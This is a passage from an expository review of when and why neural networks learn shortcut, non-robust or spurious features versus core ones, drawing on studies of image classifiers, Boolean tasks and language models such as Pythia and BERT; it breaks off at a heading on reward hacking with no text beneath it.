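Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, prove that standard training mainly learns non-robust features. In their model an image consists of patches. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature, such as a cat's ear, and many contain a weak, non-robust one that looks like noise to people. The network has two layers and slides the same filters over every patch. Let A be a filter's weight on the robust feature and B its weight on the non-robust one. Early in training, each step increases them in proportion to

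A: A² · Σ α³

B: B² · Σ β³

where α and β are the strengths of the two features in a patch, and the sums run over the patches that contain them. The cubes come from the shape of the activation function near zero.

Their simulation used one robust patch with a strength of 2 and 15 non-robust patches with a strength of 1. The attacker could shift each patch by 1.2, enough to reverse the non-robust feature but not the robust one. The cubed strengths sum to 2³ = 8 for the robust feature and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the non-robust one, so from equal starting weights the non-robust feature grows almost twice as fast. Once the network has learned it, the loss is small, little gradient remains, and the robust feature stays mostly unlearned, much as the core parity did when a shortcut was available.

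This order depends on the numbers chosen. If the robust patch had a strength of 2.5, its sum would be 15.6 and the robust feature would grow faster. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the non-robust sum is much larger, so this assumption about the data largely determines the result. Benz and colleagues make no such assumption, because they infer the order from networks trained on images. Both conclusions could be correct for different data, since the order in the theory depends on whether many weak signals outweigh a few strong ones.

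Li and Li also ran experiments on three image datasets. They built non-robust test images by reconstructing what an ordinarily trained network had encoded, and built robust ones the same way from a network trained to resist attacks. During ordinary training, networks mainly learned to classify the non-robust images. This supports the theory less than it seems to, because images rebuilt from an ordinarily trained network will contain whatever features ordinary training favours, robust or not.

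In one simulation, even a network trained on adversarial examples learned the non-robust feature first. The robust feature started to grow only around epoch 150, after the attacks had made the non-robust one useless.

There may also be no clean order. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that robust and non-robust features are entangled in trained networks, and suggests that simplicity bias may partly explain this. Overall, the evidence best fits networks learning both kinds from early on, perhaps shifting modestly toward non-robust features as accuracy improves.

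### Broad categories first, label noise last

The broad-before-narrow order that Saxe and colleagues derived looks more like an order based on meaning. For the canary, salmon, oak and rose, with every response starting at 0.001, their formula for two-layer linear networks gives these times to half the correct response:

| Distinction | Singular value | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Animals or plants | 1.73 | 2.15τ |
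| Canary or salmon | 1 | 3.45τ |
| Arbitrary catalogue codes, if added | 2.24 | 1.72τ |

Learning broad distinctions before fine ones does not favour core features. In the Waterbirds dataset, the broader difference between two pictures is usually the scenery rather than the bird, because telling an albatross from a crow requires finer distinctions than telling a lake from a forest.

Networks more reliably learn the real pattern first when the alternative is memorizing wrong labels. Nakkiran and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on points in a disc, labelled by which side of a wavy line they fall on, with 10% of the labels wrong. The network first drew an almost straight boundary, then one that followed the wave, and only near the end bent the boundary around the wrongly labelled points. It still kept the wavy line after fitting the noise.

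The correctly labelled points share a rule, so their gradients reinforce one another, while each wrong label has to shift the decision boundary on its own. A network should therefore learn a real pattern before random errors in most training runs, and in that limited sense it learns the meaningful part of a dataset first.

The same tendency also helps shortcuts. For a network that classifies by background, the 240 minority images in Waterbirds are much like mislabelled images making up 5% of the dataset, and it will be slow to fit them for a similar reason. But the bird still predicts the label in these images, so the network can eventually learn that pattern, whereas it can only memorise noise.

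### Human-defined features in melanoma classifiers

Most of these experiments use artificial features or small photographs. Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, followed a medical task, telling melanomas from harmless moles in more than 33,000 images. They chose twelve features that people had defined in advance:

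- **Medical:** the asymmetry, border and colours of the mole, and structures visible under a skin microscope.
- **Known biases:** the patient's age, sex and skin colour, and coloured patches in the picture.
- **Expected to be irrelevant:** for example, the mole's orientation and the image's number in the archive.

After every training batch, they tested whether the network's predictions and each feature were still statistically dependent given the true diagnosis. If age affects how moles look, this test could find a dependence on age even in a network that used only the diagnosis-relevant part of an image. The test can therefore show that information about a feature reaches the prediction, but not that changing the feature would change the prediction. Because no single test of this kind is reliable on all data, they ran three and took the majority result.

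One network was trained from random weights and another was first pretrained on ImageNet. Both depended on about 60% of the features after about 200 batches. Both relied heavily on colour, which is medically relevant, and both also came to use all four known biases. Neither the medically relevant features nor the biases clearly came first. If anything, the networks used the biases more toward the end of training, which is the opposite of what happens on Waterbirds.

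Both networks also used the archive number, which should contain no medical information. Images from the same source have consecutive numbers, so the number probably indicates which clinic or collection supplied the picture. It resembles the hospital token on the X-rays, except that no one can see it in the image.

Two simpler tasks in the same study had a different pattern. A small network with 100 inputs, only two of them useful, began by depending on 26. It matched a linear classifier after 13 epochs and depended on only the two useful inputs by epoch 45. Another network learned to tell handwritten threes from eights. In the first few epochs, its predictions depended on most of the 20 features tested, including how closely a digit resembled a typical sandal or shirt, but not on how closely it resembled a typical three, which the network picked up later. Much of this early dependence probably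 comes from the random starting weights, which respond to useful and useless inputs alike. Training therefore seems to work partly by discarding features, so the first feature a network's output depends on may not be one it has learned.

### The most distinctive frequencies come first

An image can be written as a sum of waves, with low frequencies making up the large shapes and high frequencies the fine detail. Networks that predict a continuous quantity usually fit low frequencies first. If classifiers did the same, they might have a built-in bias toward overall shape, which people also use to recognise objects.

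In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on artificial images with no recognisable content. They divided the frequency spectrum into four bands and made four datasets, each with four classes. In each dataset, one class contained only frequencies from a single band, which made it easy to distinguish from the others. This band was different in each dataset. The network learned the single-band class first in all four datasets, even when its band was the highest. It had no fixed preference for low frequencies and first learned whatever distinguished a class from the others.

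The result was similar for photographs. In a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the zebra pictures had unusually strong middle and high frequencies, and the hummingbird pictures were unusually weak at almost all frequencies. The network learned these two classes faster than the others in the first 1,200 training steps.

The zebra's early lead is weak evidence that meaning matters. People also recognise zebras by their stripes, but the network had learned the stripes without the rest of the animal. It classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra with 99.84% confidence. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for the zebra class in every picture, the network still recognised 80% of the zebras, but it also classified about 12% of the other pictures as zebras. The hummingbird's early lead is harder to describe in human terms, because people don't identify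 a hummingbird by its low energy across the spectrum.

### Does meaning itself explain the order?

None of these experiments shows that a network learns a feature sooner because people can recognise it. Several kept a feature's meaning constant and changed something else, and the result still changed. The same digits were a shortcut beside one picture and the core feature beside another, and the same white patch misled one architecture but not the other. In the artificial images, the class the network learned early had no meaning to anyone. A decisive test, which none of these studies ran, would match two features for difficulty, strength and correlation with the label, and make only one of them recognisable to people.

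A network that starts from random weights receives only inputs and labels, so a feature's meaning to people can affect when the network learns it only through that data. Some features that people name also have a strong, simple signal. This overlap is enough to explain why networks sometimes learn stripes, animals and clean digits early, along with shortcuts such as chest drains and lakes.

Pretraining is the main exception, because it gives the network features that were useful for labels people chose earlier, and these can influence what it uses first on a new task. Before its first update on moles, the pretrained melanoma network already depended on a quarter of the twelve features, while the network with random weights depended on none. This influence is not always helpful, since one of the features the pretrained network already depended on was the coloured patches, a known bias. The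 pretrained network later made more use of the mole's border, but only the network trained from scratch learned to use the microscopic structures that dermatologists look for.

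## What happens to a shortcut once it has been learned?

A network that learns the shortcut first may later learn the core feature and keep the shortcut, learn the core feature and gradually lose the shortcut, or never learn the core feature. The outcome depends heavily on the correlation strength, the amount of data, and how the network is trained.

### Separate units for the two features

A network can keep one feature while learning another because different hidden units can carry them. Qiu and colleagues plotted the weights of individual units during training on their parity and staircase tasks. Late in training, most units had large weights on either the spurious inputs or the core inputs. The units that carried the shortcut had learned it early and kept it. The units that eventually learned the core feature were those whose weights on the spurious inputs had not risen sharply at the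 start. In a four-layer network, the core units in one layer took input mainly from the core units in the layer below, so each feature had its own path through the network.

LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same division in their XOR simulations. The units with large weights for XOR had small weights on the shortcut, and more units learned XOR when the correlation was weaker. They observed this in networks with ten hidden units, and their theorem does not cover it.

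Shortcut units do not switch partly because the core inputs barely affect them. If a unit's weights on the core inputs add up to less than any one of its weights on the spurious inputs, the core inputs usually cannot determine whether the unit is on. Qiu and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the gradient on those core weights is then zero. The unit is no longer available for the core feature, so in a small network the shortcut could use up units that the core feature needs.

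For image networks, where the weights are harder to interpret, Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one, and counted the units that received a large weight each time. The last column below is the overlap to expect if both sets came at random from the 2,048 activations that enter the last layer of a ResNet-50:

| Dataset | Core units | Spurious units | In both sets | Expected by chance |
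|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Domino images | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 |

The counts mainly show that each feature can be read from a few units. Qiu and colleagues also read the small overlap as a sign that the network keeps the features apart, but random sets of these sizes would overlap slightly less. A better test is to remove the shared units, which lowered the decoded core correlation on Waterbirds from 0.834 to 0.779 and the decoded spurious correlation from 0.826 to 0.816. Neither feature therefore depended much on units that the other used. The evidence for separate subnetworks is still stronger in the Boolean networks, where the separation is directly visible in the weights.

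### Why the shortcut stays at high correlation and fades at low

Qiu and colleagues trained a network on data with a spurious parity of degree 4 and a core parity of degree 10, and tracked the spurious parity long after the network had learned it. When λ was high, the shortcut remained easy to decode and the total weight in the spurious units stayed high in both layers, even with a penalty on large weights. When λ was about 0.6, both measures fell as the network learned the core feature. This differs from the better-known "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses an old skill because its training data have changed, since the data here stayed the same.

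A small calculation explains much of the difference. Suppose the network has learned both features fully, and its score is

γ_c · (core feature) + γ_s · (spurious feature)

where each feature is +1 or −1. The score favours the correct label by γ_c + γ_s on majority examples and by γ_c − γ_s on minority examples. For a given core margin γ_c, the loss is lowest when

λ / (1 + e^(γ_c + γ_s)) = (1 − λ) / (1 + e^(γ_c − γ_s))

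The left side is the majority's push to increase the spurious margin γ_s, and the right side is the minority's push to reduce it. At γ_s = 0 the two denominators are equal, so the majority pushes harder whenever λ is above 0.5. The best spurious margin is therefore positive for any finite core margin. Solving the equation gives these values:

| λ | Core margin 0 | Core margin 2 | Core margin 5 | Limit for very large core margins |
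|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.92 | 2.33 | 2.30 |

Under the loss function used by Qiu and colleagues, learning the core feature perfectly only halves the best spurious margin. They state that this margin goes to zero as the core margin grows without limit, but for large core margins the 1 in each denominator becomes negligible and γ_c cancels, which leaves γ_s = ½ log(λ/(1−λ)). The correction strengthens their main point that minimizing the loss favors keeping the shortcut.

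A shortcut retained in this way may cause no errors on clean test data. At λ = 0.9 and a core margin of 2, the score favours the correct label by 3.28 on majority examples and by 0.72 on minority examples, so every prediction is correct. Qiu and colleagues' measure of reliance uses only the sign of the score, so it would be zero for the spurious feature. But the network would be 96% confident on majority examples and only 67% on minority ones. If the core feature were harder to see, for instance because a branch hid half the bird, the shortcut could determine the prediction.

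The calculation has no hidden layer, so it covers the shortcut's influence on the output but not how easily it can be decoded. The shortcut can become harder to decode, as it did at λ = 0.6, only if the hidden units lose it as well.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations fit this picture. In networks with 50 hidden units, they tracked how strongly the score favoured the correct label in each group. With a very strong correlation, the two groups' averages were equal and opposite, as they would be if the network used only the shortcut. With a weaker correlation, the minority average began below zero, then rose until the network classified both groups perfectly. At weaker correlations, the shortcut also later declined, though not completely. LaBonte and Muthukumar attribute this decline to the shortcut overshooting the level at which the majority and minority pushes balance. The table suggests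 another cause, since that level drops as the core margin grows.

### When the core feature never appears

The shortcut most clearly prevents the network from learning the core feature when the minority group has almost no examples, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem. In the Boolean experiments with unlimited fresh data and a fixed λ below 1, the shortcut only delayed learning of the core feature.

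Most real training uses a fixed dataset and a limited number of steps, so a long delay in learning the core feature can have the same effect as a permanent block. The network's output alone cannot show whether learning was delayed or blocked, or even whether the core feature is missing. A network that gets every minority image wrong may have failed to learn the core feature, or its activations may encode the feature but the last layer does not use it.

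### Last-layer retraining

Last-layer retraining can distinguish these two cases, and it is also a way to repair the network. It has five steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on the correlated data.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Take a set of examples in which all groups are equally common, and compute the frozen network's activations for them.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to these activations by logistic regression, with the true label as the target and usually with a penalty on large weights.
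5. Test the result on each group separately and report the accuracy on the worst one.

Steps 2 to 4 are the same as those for measuring the decodability of the core feature, except that the probe becomes the network's new last layer. Two 2022 studies, one by Kirichenko and colleagues and one by Izmailov and colleagues, found that retraining the last layer was enough to match the best existing methods on many benchmarks. Qiu and colleagues build on both studies. Since the earlier layers do not change, the new last layer can only use information already in the activations. If it classifies the minority groups well, the original network had encoded the core feature but given it too little weight.

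Qiu and colleagues measured last-layer weights before and after retraining. In a network trained on the parities, the average weight was 1.53 for core units and 0.97 for spurious ones. Retraining on balanced data reduced these averages to 0.57 and 0.01. The penalty shrank all the weights, but those on the shortcut almost disappeared. The margin equation predicts this, because at λ = 0.5 the best spurious margin is zero. Retraining on the original correlated data helped less, with averages of 0.57 and 0.16. LaBonte and colleagues had earlier found that a heavily penalised refit on the training data could make image classifiers more robust.

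The gain was largest early in training, when the core margin is small and the shortcut has its largest weight in the table above. A small amount of balanced data produced most of the improvement.

*The Rich and the Simple* reports worst-group accuracy before and after this procedure on Domino images in which the car or truck was the core feature and the handwritten digit the shortcut. The networks started from random weights, and each figure is an average over five runs:

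| Network and correlation | SGD, before | SGD, after | Adam, before | Adam, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 95% | 0.8% | 71.0% | 14.2% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-18, 99% | 0.0% | 60.4% | 0.2% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-34, 95% | 0.2% | 59.3% | 9.6% | 82.7% |
| ResNet-34, 99% | 0.2% | 47.6% | 0.1% | 69.1% |

SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is gradient descent on small batches, and Adam is a widely used alternative that adjusts the step size for each weight. The jump from 0.8% to 71.0% overstates how much of the core feature was recovered, because a last layer that guessed at random would score about 50%. Reaching 50% only requires ignoring the digit, so only the remaining 21 points are evidence that the network had learned something about cars and trucks. By this standard, the ResNet-34 trained with SGD at 99% correlation had learned nothing that a new last layer could use, so retraining removed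 the shortcut without a core feature to replace it.

Retraining the last layer on balanced data sometimes repairs only part of the damage. On Qiu and colleagues' harder staircase task, it raised the core correlation to 0.62, recovering about 30% of the loss caused by the spurious correlation. On their Domino images of cats and dogs, it raised the core correlation to 0.55, recovering about 54%. The remaining damage was in the earlier layers, or at least in a form that a linear layer could not undo.

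A good result on Waterbirds may only show that retraining the last layer recovered a feature from pretraining. Retraining requires enough labelled examples from the minority groups, so someone must already know what the shortcut is. It also leaves the shortcut in the activations, where another last layer fitted to correlated data could use it again.

### SGD keeps the shortcut longer than Adam

The Domino results above also depended on the optimiser, and *The Rich and the Simple* investigates this more closely on Boolean data at λ = 0.9. The networks were only 20 units wide and trained on 10,000 examples for 80,000 epochs. The experimenters tried several learning rates for each optimiser and kept the best. Although both optimisers learned the shortcut early, it soon became harder to decode with Adam, while networks trained with SGD kept it. The final decoded correlations, averaged over five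 runs, were:

| Starting weights | SGD, core | SGD, spurious | Adam, core | Adam, spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Normal, scale 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Normal, scale 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Normal, scale 1 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Adam's results hardly depend on the starting weights. With SGD, the decoded spurious correlation ranges from 0.49 to 0.95, and at two of the four settings it also varies widely between runs. SGD therefore keeps the shortcut on average, but how much it keeps depends on details that most experiments do not vary. Adam doesn't erase the shortcut, since its correlation of 0.30 means that a probe still decodes the shortcut correctly 65% of the time.

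The difference probably comes from how Adam scales its steps. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so when the shortcut shrinks the gradient toward the core feature, it also shrinks the steps. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so a weight with consistently small gradients can move about as fast as one with large gradients. *The Rich and the Simple* proves a related result for a two-layer network and data with two useful directions. Gradient descent learns to use only the simpler direction, while a version of Adam without its running averages uses both. The proof assumes unlimited data and a simplified loss, and it compares the final solutions rather than what happens to a shortcut over time.

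Adam's advantage over SGD is much less clear in pretrained image networks. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 72.0% with SGD and 73.4% with Adam, and on CelebA it was 67.6% and 68.2%. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Adam was far ahead on two text datasets, with 67.2% against 54.4% on MultiNLI and 69.6% against 43.7% on CivilComments, a toxic-comment detection task. But on CivilComments SGD was also about 11 points behind in average accuracy, so it may have trained the language model badly. Adam does not reliably protect the core feature in networks trained from scratch, either. According to their listed settings, Qiu and colleagues used Adam for their Domino images, where the core correlation still fell by almost half.

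### Large learning rates weaken the shortcut

The learning rate may matter as much as the choice of optimiser. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks at a range of constant learning rates until they classified every training example correctly. They then tested them on data without the spurious correlation. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, up to the point where training became unstable. They report the lowest and highest accuracy in each sweep:

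| Data | Network | Learning rates | Range of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity strings | Fully connected | 0.01–0.75 | 55.3–85.7% |
| Colored-MNIST | Fully connected | 0.001–0.5 | 72.7–76.1% |
| Colored-MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.25 | 68.3–91.5% |
| Colored-MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001–0.1 | 55.7–86.4% |
| Domino images, ten classes | Fully connected | 0.001–0.01 | 35.2–35.4% |
| Domino images, ten classes | ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.25 | 26.2–47.5% |

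All these networks fitted their training data perfectly, so the differences would not have shown up in training accuracy. The effect was large in the ResNets and small or absent in the fully connected networks trained on images.

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to overconfidence. At any learning rate, the network first learns the shortcut and gets the minority examples wrong. A large learning rate then makes the weights and scores grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident in these wrong answers. The loss on a confidently wrong example grows in proportion to the score, while the loss on a confidently right one shrinks exponentially. For a network that uses only the shortcut at λ = 0.95, the minority accounts for 47% of the total loss when the scores have a size of 2, and 99% when they have a size of 6. At 6, the minority's gradient against the shortcut is about 21 times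 as large as the majority's gradient in favour of it, so training behaves as if the minority group were much larger than it is.

This is related to the overshooting that LaBonte and Muthukumar describe. At λ = 0.95, the two pushes balance at a score of 2.9. A network trained with small steps could settle near this score, while one trained with large steps could go well past it and then receive a strong correction. Barsbey and colleagues found that the peak share of the loss from minority examples during training correlated very strongly with final accuracy on unbiased data. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the learning rate could affect both quantities separately.

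The benefit of a high initial learning rate seems to set in early. Barsbey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs at a learning rate of 0.1 and cut the rate to 0.001 at different points. Almost all the benefit was in place after 1,000 steps, or about two passes through the data. CIFAR-10 has no planted shortcut, but the benefit also survived a tenfold cut after 1,000 steps on Colored-MNIST, which does have one.

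These results complicate the comparison between SGD and Adam. The Domino experiments in *The Rich and the Simple* used an initial learning rate of 0.001 for SGD, the lowest rate that Barsbey and colleagues tried on similar images with a ResNet-18. Some of SGD's poor performance in those experiments may therefore come from the low learning rate rather than from SGD itself. The Boolean comparison is fairer because it used the best learning rate for each optimiser.

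Barsbey and colleagues also disagree with Qiu and colleagues about which units are stable. They classified units in a ResNet-18 by whether they responded more selectively to the digit or to its colour. At a high learning rate, nearly all the units that favoured the digit after about ten steps still did so at the end of training, but many that favoured colour no longer did. In one small network, a unit's reliance on colour grew until a single large update reset it. Qiu and colleagues trained their Boolean networks at a learning rate of 0.0001 and found that shortcut units stayed as they were. They built this stability into their theory. Learning rates are hard to compare across such different networks, but Barsbey and colleagues would expect shortcut units to persist when the steps are small.

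### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so a feature lasts only if the gradient keeps rebuilding it. For plain SGD, this is equivalent to L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. When Barsbey and colleagues varied the strength of this penalty for a ResNet-18 on Colored-MNIST, accuracy on unbiased data ranged from 71.7% to 89.7%. Varying the learning rate instead gave 72.3% to 92.2%. Combining the penalty with a high learning rate gave 92.2% to 94.3%. On the ten-class Domino images, varying the penalty alone gave 24.2% to 47.1%, again close to the range for the learning rate.

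This seems to conflict with Qiu and colleagues' finding that a strongly correlated shortcut persists even with a penalty on the weights, but Barsbey and colleagues measured accuracy, while Qiu and colleagues measured decodability and the size of the weights. The margin calculation shows that a network can classify every minority example correctly and still give the shortcut a positive weight.

A penalty can also increase the incentive to use a shortcut, because it shrinks the weights that carry the core feature as well as those that carry the shortcut. As the core margin shrinks, the spurious margin that minimises the unpenalised loss grows. At λ = 0.9, reducing the core margin from 5 to 2 raises this spurious margin from 1.11 to 1.28. Whether weight decay removes a shortcut therefore depends on which feature it weakens more, and a strong penalty could leave both weaker.

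## In what order do language models learn features?

In the experiments so far, every example had a fixed label, and a feature was core or spurious depending on whether it determined that label. Language models do most of their learning without such a label. During pretraining, a model goes through a very large collection of text and predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Any regularity that improves these predictions is a legitimate part of the task, so even a very simple one, such as "Francisco" often following "San", isn't spurious.

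A feature of text is spurious only in relation to a later task or to the behaviour that developers intend. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 2019 experiment by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, a pretrained language model. After fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) on the MultiNLI dataset, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. In the training data, 90% of the sentence pairs with this kind of overlap were labelled "entailment". Word overlap is a real pattern in pretraining text, where neighbouring sentences tend to repeat each other's words, but it becomes a shortcut when the task is to compare meanings.

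### Single words before word pairs

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the design that Refinetti and colleagues had used for images. They took models trained on real data and tested them on imitations of it. For language they used Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and published checkpoints from throughout training. One imitation text kept only the frequency of each token (unigram statistics), and another kept only the frequencies of adjacent pairs (bigram statistics). A low loss on the unigram text early in training means that a model predicts tokens by how common they are and largely ignores context.

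The loss on unigram text reached its low point before the loss on bigram text. Both low points came between steps 64 and 256 of 143,000, within the first 0.2% of training. The losses then rose until about step 1,000, presumably because the models had begun to predict the grammar and longer phrases that unigram and bigram text lack.

Later the losses fell again, but the models had not gone back to relying on word counts. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss now decreased from the start of each imitation text to the end, which suggests the model was learning the text's statistics as it read. Different random seeds hardly changed the curves. Belrose and colleagues also prove that token-sequence frequencies correspond exactly to the moments (means, covariances and so on) of the encoded text, so the order of learning in text matches the order that Refinetti and colleagues found in images.

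*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) also found that all four models it examined went through an early stage in which their predictions were close to raw token frequencies. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes an experiment by Chang and colleagues with five runs of a small GPT-2 model. The model's predictions were most similar first to the frequencies of single tokens, then to those of token pairs, and so on up to sequences of at least five tokens.

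This result probably carries over to frontier models, because the learning curves had a similar shape in Pythia models that differed in size by a factor of more than 800. But it is weak evidence about which features matter most in a finished model, since nearly all of training comes afterwards. The cause is also uncertain. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics, points out that models may learn simple patterns first only because those patterns are frequent. For example, the pair "of the" occurs far more often than any particular five-word phrase. Whether the cause is simplicity or frequency, the order does not depend on what a pattern means to people.

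### Fifty persistent features in Pythia

Tests on imitation text measure a model's output. Researchers can follow features inside the model by training sparse autoencoders on its activations at several checkpoints. *Sparse Features Through Time* (Inglis, 2024) did this for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and found simpler features early and more complex ones later. *Features have life history. And we should care* (May 2026) studies two larger Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, in much more detail.

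The researchers chose seven checkpoints: steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. At each one, they trained a separate autoencoder on each of four layers. They then compared how strongly features from neighbouring checkpoints responded to 20,000 tokens of text, and treated two features as the same if their responses had a correlation of at least 0.5. They counted a feature as persistent if it remained stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0.

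Only 51 features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one passed this test. Of these, 37 (73%) and 29 (59%), respectively, were present by step 1,000, when the smaller model still predicted text badly, with a loss above 5 nats compared with about 2.9 at the end. Roughly a third of the persistent features were already weakly active at step 0, before any training.

The selection rule partly explains this early start. A feature that first appears at step 80,000 can be present in at most three checkpoints, so it can never count as persistent, however important it becomes. The researchers show that 86% of persistent features are early if the rule requires five checkpoints, and 100% if it requires six. But the 100% is true by definition, because a feature present at all six checkpoints must have been there at step 1,000.

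Survival rates are better evidence that early features last. In the smaller model, 43% of the most broadly active quarter of features at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the most narrowly active quarter. The researchers also built a predictor from firing patterns at step 1,000, which ranked a feature that persisted above one that did not about 80% of the time. Picking out the persistent features in advance was much harder because there were so few. Only four of the 37 features the predictor ranked highest persisted.

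A feature's firing pattern settled much earlier than its direction, which is the vector it contributes to the activations. At step 1,000 the firing patterns already resembled their final form, while the directions were barely closer to their final values than random vectors would be. Putting the directions from step 1,000 into the finished autoencoders raised the loss by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one, slightly more than removing the features altogether. The early directions were therefore useless to the finished model, perhaps partly because the whole activation space changes during training, so that even a direction that suited the model at step 1,000 would no longer fit.

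To measure how much the models depend on these features, the researchers replaced the activity of all of them at once with its average. They did the same for two comparison groups of about the same size. One contained features equally high in a hierarchy of broad and narrow features but which had not persisted. The other contained features at the bottom of the hierarchy that were active about as often.

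| Features removed | Rise in loss, 160M model (95% interval) | Rise in loss, 410M model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| High in the hierarchy, not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Bottom of the hierarchy | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

A rise of 0.90 nats means the typical probability the model gives the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.5. Persistent features clearly matter more than non-persistent ones in the larger model, but in the smaller model the intervals for the two groups overlap. The bottom row also differs between the models, so a feature's place in the hierarchy is not a reliable guide to its importance.

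The most important persistent features were hard for people to interpret. The researchers had a language model label each of the 51 features in the smaller model from the tokens that activated it most. It labelled 32 with high or medium confidence, including features for sentence openers such as "However" and for the wording of software licences. Removing these 32 together raised the loss by 0.001 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. The other 19 responded mostly to fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, replacement symbols for unreadable bytes, and similar scraps of text. Removing them raised the loss by 0.91 nats, although the interval is wide, from 0.06 to 2.55.

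These features aren't spurious, because a model has to recognise an unfinished character to predict the rest of it. Like the pixel patterns that Geirhos and colleagues describe, they are predictive, but people can't name them. The result is about how much the model depends on the features, and doesn't show that the unreadable ones formed earlier.

The study is weaker evidence about frontier models than the imitation-text experiments are. It covers two small models trained on the same text. In the smaller model, no persistent features survived in the last layer examined, because its activations collapsed into a few dimensions late in training. The study also uses no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000, when the models progress from single words to pairs. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) covers this period better, with checkpoints at steps 10, 100 and 1,000.

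Using autoencoders to identify features adds uncertainty. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained on the final checkpoint of the smaller Pythia model fails on early checkpoints, and avoids this problem by fitting one shared set of features to many checkpoints at once. The study of persistent features instead matched features between separate autoencoders. But Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that even two autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint can share as few as 30% of their features.

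### What pretraining leaves for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning reintroduces a label, which the model can predict using core or spurious features. By then, pretraining has already made some features easier to use than others. Lovering and colleagues tested whether this ease of use predicts which feature a fine-tuned model relies on.

Lovering and colleagues used minimum description length, which Voita and Titov proposed for probes, to measure how easily a model can extract each feature on its own. This length is roughly the area under the loss curve of a classifier learning to detect the feature, so a feature that the classifier learns quickly has a short description. The researchers then trained models on data in which the two features usually occurred together, and varied the share of examples that had the spurious feature without the core one. If that share is 10%, the two features agree on 90%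 of the examples, which is a correlation strength of 0.9.

The first experiments used a small network trained from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2, which had a description length of about 0.4 kilobits. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, at 0.29 kilobits, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the examples contradicted the spurious feature. The correlation strength at that point was 0.999, so even a very strong correlation did not produce a shortcut when the core feature was just as easy to learn. When the core feature was that the first and last numbers matched, at 398 kilobits, the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

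The language experiments used 20 small datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In one, the core feature was agreement between subject and verb, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" leaves only the spurious one. Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned T5, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on these datasets, along with an older type of network in which only the word vectors were pretrained. Across the synthetic and language experiments, which feature the models used correlated statistically significantly with how easily the features could be extracted relative to each other and with the amount of contrary evidence.

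Pretraining can therefore change the order. Agreement between a subject and a distant verb is hard to learn from 2,000 sentences, but a model that has already learned it from billions of words can use it almost at once. T5 and BERT did well on the full test sets, while the network with only word vectors did poorly on many of them. However, a model may not use the core feature even when it is decodable. Probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy, yet BERT still relied on word overlap in the example of the lawyer and the judge, perhaps because overlap was even easier to use.

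These experiments measured which feature the models used after fine-tuning, so they show the order of learning only indirectly. Lovering notes that they also don't establish a causal link, and suggests testing for one by training a model on an intermediate task that makes a feature easier to extract, then checking whether the model uses it more. The exact numbers come from models that are several years old and tiny by current standards, but the principle should still apply to frontier models. Because frontier models pretrain on far more text, many meaningful features should be easy for them to extract from the start. Simple cues are still easy to extract too, so this narrows the shortcut's advantage but doesn't necessarily reverse it.

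### When reward hacking begins

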